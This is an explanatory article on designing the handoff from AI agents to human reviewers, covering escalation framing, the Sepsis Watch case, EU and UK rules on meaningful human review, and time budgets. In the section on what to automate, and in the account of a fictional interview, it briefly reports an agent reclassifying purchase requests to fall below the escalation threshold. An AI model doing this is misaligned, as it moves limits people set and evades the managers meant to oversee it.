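# Designing the human handoff before the model: what the person needs to decide, and in how much time

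## The advice to start with the handoff, and where it comes from

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that uses other software to carry out a task in several steps, such as looking up a record, comparing it with a rule, and sending a message. When the agent cannot finish a case, or has no authority to finish it, it passes the case to a person. Passing a person a whole case, or one decision within it, is an *escalation*. The *handoff* is the whole transfer, which includes the escalation, what the agent sends with the case, the person's decision, and the return of that decision to the workflow.

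Designing the handoff first means working out this transfer before picking a model or writing a prompt (the instructions the model runs on). The team asks the *receiving person*, who will decide the escalated cases, what they would need to see to decide in under two minutes. The team then works backward from the answer to determine what information has to arrive with the case, what data the agent must fetch and which checks it must run, and chooses the model last.

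### The interview behind the advice

The two-minute wording comes from an interview that TinyFish published in 2026. Femi Oduya, the engineer who gives the advice, is fictional. TinyFish explains at the top of the page that its series sometimes runs hypothetical interviews with composite characters, whose problems it takes from publicly documented patterns. The company builds web agents that automate repetitive online tasks for enterprises, according to Reuters' *AI agent startup TinyFish raises $47 million in ICONIQ-led round* (2025), so it has a commercial interest in how people think about agents. The figures in the interview are illustrative and aren't evidence that the method works.

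In the story, a mid-size professional services firm asks Oduya to automate purchase approvals. The agent approves requests under $500 on its own if they match policy. Requests from $500 to $5,000 go to a manager with a recommendation, and anything above $5,000 needs a director. The firm's leadership judges the project by its autonomous completion rate, the share of requests that the agent finishes without a person. That rate reaches about 62% in the lowest tier. But most of the requests and money are in the middle tier, where the first version of the agent just sends managers the same notification with a link that they received before the agent existed.

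In the fourth month an engineer who has been timing the managers finds that each review takes eight minutes on average. She asks whether the agent's job might be to get the review down to ninety seconds, and not to complete the approval at all. The team gives up the completion rate as its target and builds a *handoff packet*, the structured information that goes to the receiving person with the case. The packet holds:

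- the agent's recommendation, with a confidence score
- every policy rule the agent checked, with a pass or a fail
- similar approvals from the past twelve months and how they turned out
- flags, such as a supplier missing from the preferred list
- a one-line summary

Managers now decide in ninety seconds. The packet is the turning point, although other things go wrong: the agent works from last year's policy table, and it later reclassifies requests so that they fall below the escalation threshold.

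The story is plausible, but nobody in it checks whether the ninety-second decisions are as good as the eight-minute ones, which is what a finance department would most want to know. A manager who approves every recommendation unread can also finish in ninety seconds. Accepting a system's recommendation when it is wrong is called *over-reliance*, and timing decisions is not enough to distinguish it from efficiency.

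Others in the trade give similar advice. MetaCTO's *How We Decide When an Agent Hands Off to a Human* recommends that a named role receive every escalation, with enough context to decide without redoing the work. It warns that reviewers who can't reconstruct the agent's reasoning start rubber-stamping. MetaCTO is a consultancy that sells agent projects, and agreement between two sellers suggests little more than that the idea is current.

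### The arithmetic of short runs

Oduya also calculates that if each step of an agent's work is correct 95% of the time, a run of twelve steps will be entirely correct 0.95¹² ≈ 54% of the time, and a run of three steps 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time. He concludes that short autonomous runs ending in a rich handoff are better than long autonomous chains.

The arithmetic is correct if steps fail independently and any single error spoils the result. But real steps often share a cause of failure. If the agent reads an out-of-date policy table, every step that uses the table goes wrong. With each step still succeeding 95% of the time, a twelve-step chain succeeds in 95% of runs if the steps all fail in the same runs, but in only 40% (1 − 12 × 0.05) if no two steps ever fail in the same run. For three steps, the range is 85% to 95%. The 54% figure is therefore one point in a wide range, and a team that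 wants to know its agent's end-to-end reliability has to measure it directly.

A bigger problem is that a three-step run leaves someone to do the other nine steps. Suppose the agent does all twelve, in four runs of three, and a person looks at the case after each run. If that person notices nothing, the chance that everything is right is (0.95³)⁴, which is 54% again. If the person catches and repairs a hypothetical half of the failed runs, and never spoils a good one, the chance rises to 74%. If they catch and repair nine in ten, it is 94%. Stopping more often helps only if the person catches errors. That seems a better reason to design the handoff carefully than the one Oduya gives.

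### How often deployed agents stop for a person

The interview does rely on one real study. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They based their main survey results on the 86 responses about systems in production or in pilots. Of these systems, 68% run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% use people to evaluate what the agent produces.

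TinyFish also quotes the study as finding that 47% of systems run fewer than five steps before a person intervenes. The figure is in the paper, but it represents only about 28 systems, because 60 respondents answered that question. It also measures something slightly different from escalation. Pan and colleagues asked how many steps could run before the system required "user input", and they defined a user as human or non-human. Only about 8% of the deployed systems mainly serve other software, but a customer typing the next message would count as user input, just as a manager approving a payment would.

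The 74% comes from only 31 respondents, who could tick every evaluation method they had in use. It therefore measures how many use human checks, not how many put them first. Just over half also had a language model judge the outputs.

Oduya cites this study for two claims. The first is that teams keep runs short on purpose, which the interviews support. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they limited steps because of the complexity of the problem, the unpredictability of the agent's planning and the time that long runs take. The second is that short runs outperform long ones, but the study does not support this because Pan and colleagues did not compare results by number of steps.

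The sample is also not representative of industry. Pan and colleagues found respondents through their own professional networks and at events for people who build agents. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and some companies could not take part because of their own policies. Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence about practice, not as fixed estimates of how common anything is.

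The case studies are in some ways more useful for handoff design than the percentages. Sixteen of the 20 agents follow a workflow that people laid out in advance, and in production the agent commonly suggests an action, which an expert then approves. In one case, engineers carry out what an agent recommends for keeping a site running. A team building an agent like these knows before it starts where the person will come in. The study can't show how long that person takes to decide, because its questionnaire has no question about it, though it covers in some detail how long the system may take to respond.

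Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives newer figures, based on about a million tool calls (single uses of outside software by an agent) made through the company's public interface for developers. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic also classified the reasons its coding agent, Claude Code, stops on its own. The most common, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, while asking for approval before an action made up 11%. So an escalation is often a question about what the person wants, and a packet designed for yes-or-no approvals would fit it badly. The data come only from Anthropic, nearly half of the tool calls are software engineering, and Claude did the classifying.

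### The purchase example and three kinds of time

The company in this example and its numbers are invented, but it has the same three spending tiers as Oduya's. At 1 pm the agent escalates a request for $3,200 of office chairs to the manager who holds the budget. The supplier is not on the company's preferred list, and its quote expires at 5 pm. The manager gets twelve such cases a day and can spare thirty minutes in total for them. When the company tested her on old requests, she needed four minutes per case to get 95 in 100 right.

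Three lengths of time bear on this case, and they are easy to run together.

| Term | Definition | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Response window | Clock time from the escalation to the last moment at which a decision still has its effect | 4 hours, from 1 pm to the expiry of the quote |
| Time budget | Minutes of attention per case that the workload leaves the receiving person | 2.5 minutes (30 minutes for 12 cases) |
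| Decision time | Minutes of attention a person needs to decide a case to a stated standard of accuracy | 4 minutes, for 95 right in 100 |

The manager's deadline is four hours away, but she has only thirty minutes to spend on twelve cases that take four minutes each, or 48 minutes in total. A later deadline would not help, since the cases would only wait longer. Sending her fewer cases or finding a second approver would raise the time budget for each case, and a better packet might reduce the decision time. If neither happens, she will still decide the cases, but too quickly to decide them well.

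Oduya's question has this problem because it specifies "under two minutes". That could be the time the workload allows or the time the decision takes, but the figure isn't derived from either in the interview. In the invented company, two minutes would be wrong for both.

Recent technical work treats parts of this separately. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for exchanges between people and agents, describes an agent that can't tell whether a customer with two active orders wants to cancel one or both. The agent sends a question with a fixed set of answers and a *default action*, which the workflow takes if nobody replies within a configured time. For the chairs, the default action might be to let the quote lapse or to place the order. Someone has to choose, and a timer set without checking the quote could run out long before 5 pm, or after it.

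*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) deals more directly with the time budget. It treats a person's attention as a limited resource that several agents share, so the right moment for one agent to ask depends on what the others need. It also finds that giving an agent more work it can do without an answer can lead it to ask sooner, because it then spends less time idle while it waits, and this increases the demand on the person.

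Finding out what the manager needs involves three more terms. *Elicitation* is learning what a system must do from the people who will use it, through interviews, observation and trials. A *closed case* is a past case whose right answer the company now knows, so it can be used in interviews and tests. *Provenance* is the record of where a stated fact came from and when it was true. For example, it might show that the agent took the supplier's status from the preferred list, and that the list dates from last quarter.

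There are also ready-made lists of what to put in the packet. The minimum in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes the original goal word for word, the reason for the escalation with supporting evidence, and suggested next steps, clearly labelled as suggestions. That is a reasonable start for almost any agent, but the company has to learn from the manager whether she also needs the chair supplier's delivery record.

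### The missing comparison

A direct test of the advice would start some projects from the handoff and similar ones from the model, then compare how quickly and accurately people decided at the end. No such published study has turned up, though a fuller search might find one. The study would be expensive to run. Of the deployed systems for which Pan and colleagues got an answer, only 39% had been compared with any non-agentic alternative, and a team that has not compared its agent with the old process is unlikely to have built the agent twice.

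The nearest evidence for this advice is indirect. The RAND Corporation interviewed 65 experienced data scientists and engineers for a 2024 study of why AI projects fail. According to TechSpot, the most common cause was that the people commissioning the work misunderstood or miscommunicated the problem. Starting from a named decision and a named person should help with that, but any other careful way of gathering requirements might help too. The study also predates most of today's agents.

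In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) argue for a related order of work: a team should decide early whose understanding matters, what those people should understand and why, and let the answers shape the architecture. They apply the approach to two hypothetical cases, which they say do not show that it is effective. They also note that people can find an explanation clear without understanding it. Similarly, a manager may say a packet looks fine without having understood it.

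A serious objection to the advice is that the cases a person receives depend on the model. If an agent escalates whenever its confidence is low, the cases it escalates will vary from model to model, and nobody can show the receiving person typical examples before a model has run. The objection is weak for purchases between $500 and $5,000, since a spending rule picks the cases and the company has years of old ones to look at. Where the model's uncertainty picks them, the most a team can do at the outset is draft the handoff from past cases, run a cheap model to see what it escalates, and expect to redo a good part of the draft.

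## Choosing which decisions go to a person, and to whom

The purchasing software shows the $3,200 chair order as one approval, but the company has to settle at least four questions before it pays: whether policy allows the purchase, whether the office needs the chairs, whether the price is fair, and whether to buy from a supplier outside its preferred list. The agent can answer the first by comparing the request with the policy, and it can compare the price with past quotes. The employee who asked for the chairs knows best whether the office needs them. Only the supplier question clearly warrants the manager's 2.5 minutes.

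To find these questions, a team can review some closed cases, mark each point where the case could have gone another way, and note who or what settled it. The team will find that many of these points don't need a person and that a few had nobody in charge of them.

### Writing the decision as a question

An escalation that reads "please review this request" leaves the manager to work out what is in doubt, what she may do about it and what a mistake would cost. She will probably either repeat the agent's checks or trust them. "Approve this vendor, which left the preferred list, or send it back?" gives her the doubt and the two possible answers. The team can only write that question if it has already settled several other things. For the chairs, the entry in the company's list of decisions might look like this (all details invented):

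- Question: approve this vendor, which left the preferred list, or send the request back?
- Cost of wrongly approving: the chairs may arrive late or faulty, and the purchase loses the preferred suppliers' discount.
- Cost of wrongly sending back: the quote lapses at 5 pm and the same chairs cost $400 more next week.
- Can it be undone? An approval can, until the vendor ships. After that a return costs 15% of the price. A lapsed quote is gone.
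- Who has authority: the manager who holds the budget, up to $5,000.
- What happens next: if she approves, the agent places the order. If she sends it back, the agent asks the employee to pick a preferred supplier.

Filling in the entry tests whether there is a decision to make and whether someone has the authority to make it. If both answers lead to the same next step, there is no decision and the message is only a notification. If nobody can say who may approve a vendor outside the list, the company has to settle that before it builds anything, because the agent would have no one to escalate to.

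A closed question also limits the manager to answers the team thought of. She may know, for example, that another department is about to give away thirty chairs. A third answer, "neither, because...", lets her say so. If a decision often gets that answer, the team is probably asking the wrong question.

*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from MIT CISR, a research centre at MIT's business school, calls this part of a decision "framing". Framing covers the problem, the constraints and what counts as success, and it comes before acting on the decision and learning from the result. At One New Zealand, the briefing's example telecoms company, the business units own the framing of each use of AI, and no agent goes live without a named business owner who answers for its outcomes. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles accounts, while a finance manager inside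 the AI team looked after it day to day. The owner is not always the receiving person, so the list of decisions needs both names.

### Four kinds of handoff

In the chair question, the agent asks the manager to approve one action. An agent can also ask a person to choose among options, supply a missing fact, or take over the case.

| Kind of handoff | Example (invented) | What the person has to do | Likely failure |
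|---|---|---|---|
| Approve one action | Order the chairs from this vendor? | Look for a reason to refuse, and have the authority to refuse | Approving unread |
| Choose among options | These chairs this week, or a preferred supplier's in three weeks for $300 less? | Compare the options and know what the company values more | The best option is missing from the list |
| Supply a missing fact | Are there spare chairs in storage? | Know the answer or where to look | A guess enters the record as a fact |
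| Take over the case | The vendor disputes the order. Please finish it. | Reconstruct what has happened so far, then do the remaining work | Repeating or contradicting something the agent already did |

The kinds of handoff differ most in how long they take and who can answer. Supplying a missing fact requires no authority, so the agent should ask the employee who wants the chairs, not the manager. A takeover may need an hour, so a company that promises its managers two-minute decisions has to put takeovers in a separate queue. Teams tend to build for approvals, though Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped more often to offer a choice.

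One case can also involve several kinds of handoff. The agent might ask the employee about storage, then the manager about the vendor, and hand the whole case to the purchasing department if the vendor later disputes the terms.

*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) classifies the same handoffs by why the agent needs a person. The agent may lack a capability, such as judgment or the ability to act in the physical world, information that only the person has, including their preferences, or authority. A missing fact is an information problem and an approval is mostly an authority problem, while a choice can involve all three. The distinction matters because a better model may have the missing capability but would still lack the authority.

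Tang and colleagues tested the idea on 32 people, half planning trips and half writing story outlines. Each person did the task twice, in 15-minute runs with the same underlying model, once leading an ordinary chat assistant and once with an agent that led the work and called on them when it needed something. They report better results and less effort with the agent in the lead. But the participants were sitting in front of the task the whole time, and the trips were theirs to plan, unlike a manager whom an agent interrupts at 1 pm about someone else's chairs. The participants also described their own abilities and authority in a questionnaire beforehand, whereas a company couldn't let people state their own spending limits.

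### What to automate and what to leave to people

MIT CISR sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity depends on how clearly the data determine the answer. Risk is the damage a wrong decision would cause, including how hard it would be to reverse.

When both are low, MIT CISR calls the decision routine and recommends automating it while a process owner watches the patterns. One New Zealand's example is an agent that turns marketers' requests into lists of customers. In the invented company, buying a $90 keyboard from a preferred supplier would be routine. When both are high, the decision is strategic and people lead, with AI supplying analysis. One New Zealand treats balancing demand and capacity in its network as strategic because it trades reliability against cost. In the invented company, dropping the supplier of half the furniture would also be strategic.

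Work with high ambiguity and low risk, such as drafting ideas for a marketing campaign, is a good place for people to experiment with AI and throw most of the results away. When ambiguity is low and risk is high, MIT CISR mostly advises against requiring human approval, though many teams would add it by instinct. One New Zealand's leaders decided that the company must never get a price wrong for a customer, so they set limits on its customer-service agents and let them act inside those limits. A person who checked every answer would have slowed the service without necessarily improving it. Under this approach, people handle the exceptions and a named owner of the risk improves the system.

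Leaving unambiguous decisions to the agent seems right when a rule settles the answer, because a person would only add another reading of the same data, and a tired one by the fortieth case. But a decision can also look unambiguous when the data is wrong. A chair vendor's status will look clear to an agent using last year's preferred vendor list, even if that status has since changed. A team should check how often the underlying records are out of date before it calls a decision unambiguous.

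Risk combines the size of a loss with whether anyone can reverse it, but the two don't always go together. The company can return $3,000 of chairs, but it can't take back a $50 order that reveals a confidential office move. It is safer to list them separately, as above. The matrix also leaves out whether the person would improve the decision. Tang and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others, in which combining people with AI tended to help where people alone were better than the AI, and often hurt where the AI alone was better. If the manager is worse than the agent at spotting a bad vendor, asking her to approve vendors may add delay and errors. The company might still want her approval for accountability, but it should recognize that as the reason.

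A team can automate a decision when reliable data settle it and mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. If errors would be more serious, the team can still automate the decision if it can state firm limits and catch the exceptions. People should set those limits, including the $500 and $5,000 thresholds and the policy itself. In Oduya's story, the agent began to reclassify requests so that they fell below the threshold, which in effect moved the limit. Most other decisions are candidates for a handoff. These criteria apply to types of decisions, and a team can't escalate individual cases by expected loss until it has the data to estimate that loss.

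The evidence for the matrix is thin. MIT CISR, which is funded by companies, built it from about thirty interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. Nobody has compared firms that sort decisions this way with firms that don't. A decision's category can also change. One New Zealand has been adding automation to the network decisions that the briefing describes as led by people, so it is worth dating each classification to prompt a later review.

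### Choosing the receiving person: Sepsis Watch

The best-documented example of choosing the person along with the model is Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system that Duke University Hospital launched in November 2018. It estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for every adult in the emergency department. US hospitals are supposed to complete a "bundle" of tests and treatments after detecting sepsis, some within three hours and the rest within six. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the hospital built the system.

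The Duke team chose rapid response nurses, who look after deteriorating patients across the hospital, to receive the handoff. The emergency physician, who diagnoses and treats the patient, was the more obvious choice, but Duke's earlier automated warnings about deteriorating patients had worn staff out without improving outcomes. A nurse watches the list on a tablet, reads the charts of patients who meet the criteria for sepsis or are at high risk, and phones the physician in charge. Only after the physician confirms sepsis does the nurse move the patient to a treatment list and follow up until the bundle is complete.

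This splits the handoff between the nurse, who has time to look, and the physician, who has the authority to decide. In the invented company, a purchasing officer could fill the nurse's role by checking vendors outside the preferred list before the manager sees them.

Because the chosen nurses move around, the software had to work on tablets and phones. The team agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour and set the alert threshold with that in mind. There were about seven high-risk patients a day on average, plus 14 who already met the criteria. Clinical leaders cared most about positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. They were willing to give up explanations of the model's scores to raise it, since the treatment for sepsis is largely the same whatever the cause.

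Sendak and colleagues say, however, that the Duke team designed the handoff and the model concurrently, and gathered requirements from staff before writing code. The steps overlapped and were repeated. The work took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and trainees. In the last four weeks before the launch, nearly a dozen hours a week went into building relationships between nurses and physicians who had barely worked together. A company can't expect the same result if it only spends an afternoon assigning decisions from an organisation chart.

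#### What the developers learned after launch

One early change was whom the nurses called to get treatments finished. They had been phoning the charge nurse who ran intake, who was supposed to pass the message on, but the team found that the information had to go straight to the bedside nurse who would act on it. The hospital also turned on a feature in its records system that shows which physician currently covers each patient. Naming a role such as "the attending physician" or "the budget holder" isn't enough for an escalation, because the escalation has to go to one person who can be reached at that hour.

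Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians a few months after the launch. The nurses liked the system more than the physicians did. Physicians preferred a nurse's call to the pop-up alerts they were used to ignoring, but the calls still interrupted them and often gave them no new information. One complained that whenever he ordered blood cultures, a nurse called an hour later to say the patient had been flagged, though he had already thought of infection. The hospital later stopped requiring a call when the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or had started treatment.

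Using a nurse as an intermediary also added delay. Some nurses waited for more results in the chart before they felt confident enough to call, although the model was already informative in a patient's first hour. One said it could take an hour or two to reach a busy physician. Physicians asked the nurses to explain risk scores that the system couldn't explain. The nurses also didn't feel able to push back. One said she didn't argue if a physician wasn't worried about sepsis, because he had seen the patient and she had only seen a screen. An intermediary without authority can bring a case to someone's attention, but is a weak check on that person's mistakes.

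The nurses made the arrangement work in ways nobody had specified. They grouped calls by area of the department, avoided calling during shift changes, and mentioned something from the chart to show they had read it. Elish and Watkins call this repair work in *Repairing Innovation*, because the system disrupted relations between nurses and doctors and the nurses repaired them, mostly unnoticed. A time budget that covers only reading and clicking would omit this work.

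Four of Sandhu's 15 interviewees had helped to design Sepsis Watch, which may have made the findings more favorable. The interviews are better evidence of which problems can occur than of how common they are.

#### What Duke showed about outcomes

Sendak and colleagues report no results for patients. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which ran the project, reports in *Sepsis Watch* that compliance with the three-hour bundle doubled during the pilot compared with the average of the previous two years. The comparison has no control group, and staff who know that the hospital is tracking bundles may complete more of them with or without a model. Sendak and colleagues also found that 51% of patients with sepsis got the three-hour antibiotics, lactate test and blood culture from March to August 2018, before the launch. That rate can't double, so the institute must have used a different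 measure or a lower starting point.

Duke also registered a before-and-after trial whose main outcome was bundle compliance and whose other outcomes included deaths. BiotechHunter's copy of the registry entry, *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, lists 32,003 participants and a completion date of July 2019. Published outcome results are hard to find, though some may exist. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the model predicts sepsis in another health system's emergency departments, rather than its effect on these outcomes.

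The closest evidence on patient outcomes comes from a model other than Sepsis Watch. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compares care in two emergency departments before and after they adopted the model, and reports a 5.0-point rise in bundle compliance and a 1.9-point fall in in-hospital sepsis deaths. Nurses reported notifying a physician in about 55% of cases, and in those cases antibiotics came sooner. That fits the idea that the handoff matters, but nurses may call sooner about patients who look sicker, and other changes at the hospitals could have contributed to the before-and-after differences. Sepsis Watch is therefore good evidence that a hospital can design a role and a model together and that staff will use the result, but it doesn't show that patients did better because of it.

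### What the law requires of the person who decides

For some decisions, the company isn't free to choose whether they go to a person. The rules below protect individuals, so they will rarely apply when the company buys chairs from another company. They would matter a great deal if it used the same agent to reject job applicants.

The EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, so over-reliance is a design problem for the developer as well as a training problem for the user. For remote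 biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Neither article applies yet to most of these systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

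Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by specific laws or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. According to guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a company does not avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve". The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

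The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her, and it argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans almost every time.

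This means that having a person at the end of the process doesn't make the decision a human one if the agent's recommendation nearly always determines the outcome. The Court gave no percentage. Reviewers may agree often because the recommendations are good, but a company whose reviewers accept 99% of them should be able to show what the reviewers looked at. The law may also treat a supplier that sells only the recommendation as the decision-maker.

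#### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 in British law. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* gives 5 February 2026 as the starting date and describes the change as a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Companies may automate more if people can learn about the decision, object to it and get a human to look at it. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, still face tighter restrictions.

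The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has yet to settle what "meaningful" requires in practice. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) opened for consultation as a draft in March 2026. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version later in the year, with a statutory code to follow. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently.

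Inside Privacy's legal summary of the draft, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, says that the reviewer should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. It also says that designing a system doesn't count as meaningful involvement, because the designers finish before any real decision comes up. A carefully designed handoff is therefore not enough by itself. Another legal summary, Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, says that the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, adds that human review should be timely, competent and more than a token gesture.

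| Rule | Information | Competence | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | What the system can and can't do, and how to read its output | Necessary competence and training | To disregard or reverse an output and stop the system | No figure, but enough for effective oversight |
| GDPR Article 22, with SCHUFA | All the relevant data, beyond the score | Enough to assess the case | To reach a different decision | No figure, but enough that the score doesn't decide by itself |
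| UK Act, with the ICO's draft guidance | The system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Training and qualifications to understand these | To change the outcome | Before the decision takes effect |

The entries under time are mostly inferences, because none of these rules specifies how long a review should take. A reviewer's authority means little without enough time to use it. At the American insurer Cigna, for example, doctors reportedly signed off on claim denials in seconds.

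The default action needs care for the same reason. Suppose an agent recommends rejecting a job applicant, the recruiter doesn't answer within the response window, and the workflow sends the rejection. Nobody took part in that decision, so on a plain reading of either the EU or the UK test it was solely automated, even if the recruiter's screen was well designed. Keeping the application open by default avoids this problem but makes the queue longer.

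## How much time the person has

None of these laws gives a figure in minutes, so a company has to work one out. It needs to calculate the response window and the time budget separately, because a case can have four hours left in its window but only ninety seconds of the person's time in the budget.

### How industrial plants set a time for every alarm

Chemical plants and refineries have long had to calculate how much time an operator has to respond to an alarm. Operators watch the process on control-room screens, and an alarm means they need to act before something gets worse. When plants replaced analog panels with digital control systems, they justified the cost by cutting the number of operators by about 75%, according to Nicholas Sands in Control Global's *A step-by-step approach to managing alarms*. Sands co-chairs the committee behind ISA-18.2, the American standard for managing alarms.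 The new systems also made alarms much easier to add, so fewer operators had to answer more alarms.

ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a response". Siemens' *Alarm Management* (2010) calls the need for a response one of the most important principles in the field, because a signal that needs no response isn't an alarm. Control Engineering's *Implementing Alarm Management per the ANSI/ISA-18.2 Standard* explains that the international standard, IEC 62682, is based on ISA-18.2.

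Engineers apply the principle in a review called *alarm rationalisation*, in which they go through the possible alarms and justify each one. In Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation*, the team first checks that the alarm is valid, determines what happens if nobody acts, and documents the cause, the corrective action and the operator's response time. It then assigns a priority and decides at what reading the alarm should go off. The team needs the response time to choose that reading because an alarm on a filling tank, for example, has to sound early enough for someone to close the valve.

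According to Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization*, the team also compares the time available to prevent the consequence with the longest an operator takes to respond. If the response time is longer, the alarm has to go off earlier or the plant needs some other protection.

Priority usually comes from a grid that combines the severity of the consequence with the time available (NIH, *Alarm Management*, 2022). Plants can override the grid, for example by giving every alarm for an immediate danger to life the highest priority (E2G, *Reduction of Nuisance Alarms by Implementing the Alarm Management Lifecycle*).

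The purchasing company can review its escalations in the same way. Its entry for the chair decision already gives the question, the possible answers and the person with authority, but it needs a response time and a priority too. A grid for purchases might look like this (all values invented):

| Loss if nobody answers | Under 1 hour left | 1 to 8 hours left | More than 8 hours left |
|---|---|---|---|
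| Under $100 | Medium | Low | Low |
| $100 to $1,000 | High | Medium | Low |
| Over $1,000 | High | High | Medium |

If the quote for the chairs lapses, the company will pay $400 more next week, so the case has medium priority at 1 pm and high priority after 4 pm. A list sorted by arrival time would still show it below a keyboard request from the morning that can wait until Friday.

The comparison with alarms has limits. An operator's corrective action is usually known in advance, whereas the manager is involved because the right answer is in doubt. Her deadline also comes from a line on a quote, which the agent can misread. Much of the published guidance on alarms comes from companies that sell alarm systems or advice, so it reflects what engineers consider good practice more than what has measurably worked.

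### Calculating the response window

The first estimate for the chairs, four hours, assumes that an approval takes effect at once. If the agent needs up to 30 minutes to issue the order and get the vendor's confirmation, the person must decide by 4:30 pm, which leaves a response window of three and a half hours.

The manager won't have all of that either. The full calculation starts when the employee submits the request (times invented):

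| Step | Time | Left before 5 pm |
|---|---|---|
| Employee submits the request at 12:40 pm | | 260 minutes |
| Agent checks the request and escalates at 1 pm | 20 minutes | 240 minutes |
| Manager is in meetings, then clears earlier cases until 3:50 pm | 170 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Order takes effect after the decision | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |

The manager can start the case at 3:50 pm, which leaves her 40 minutes for a decision that takes four. If her last meeting runs an hour over, she will be 20 minutes too late to save the quote.

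The company should base its time estimate for each step on days with long delays. If it used average times, many cases would arrive too late, because delays are often longer than average. The plants' comparison uses the operator's longest response time for this reason.

When the result is negative or close to it, time is often easiest to recover at the start. The agent can detect within a minute that the vendor is off the preferred list, so it could send the manager the question at 12:41 pm and add its price comparison while she is in her meeting. This is equivalent to moving an alarm's trigger point. The company could also ask the vendor to extend the quote, or let a second manager answer. A faster review would hardly help, since 170 of the 260 minutes pass before anyone looks at the case.

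### Calculating the time budget

The time budget comes from a division:

time budget = total attention available × planned load ÷ number of cases

The planned load is the share of the managers' reviewing time that the company intends to fill. It should be below 100%, because cases come in bursts and people get interrupted.

Suppose the company extends the agent to all its offices (figures invented). The agent now escalates 240 cases a day, and a manager who looks everything up herself takes 8 minutes per case, so the cases would take 32 hours a day. Four managers can each spare two hours a day, a total of 8 hours. That allows 2 minutes per case, or 90 seconds if the company plans to fill only 75% of that time.

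The managers in Oduya's story also achieved ninety seconds, but here the figure is only the result of a division. It would be the same for keyboards and server contracts, and it doesn't show that anyone can decide on either well in that time.

Companies often don't calculate how much staff time escalations will take, according to tianpan.co's *The Human Escalation Path Nobody Staffed*, a blog post about AI agents in customer service. If an agent handles 10,000 conversations a day and escalates 5% of them, people must handle 500 cases a day, which takes about 67 hours at 8 minutes each. The post argues that the team receiving the cases should agree to the volume and a response time before launch. It offers no data on how often companies skip the calculation. Duke limits each Sepsis Watch nurse to four high-risk alerts an hour, which allows fifteen minutes per alert.

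#### Why waits grow near full load

Planning for 75% looks wasteful until the cases start to queue. For one person who takes cases in order of arrival, the simplest formula in queueing theory is:

average wait = average time per case × load ÷ (1 − load)

The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and vary a good deal in length. Each of the four managers gets 60 cases in her two hours, or one every two minutes on average, so her load depends on how long she spends on each:

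| Time per case | Load | Average wait before she starts a case |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 50% | 1 minute |
| 90 seconds | 75% | 4.5 minutes |
| 108 seconds | 90% | 16 minutes |
| 114 seconds | 95% | 36 minutes |
| 120 seconds | 100% | No stable average, because the queue keeps growing |

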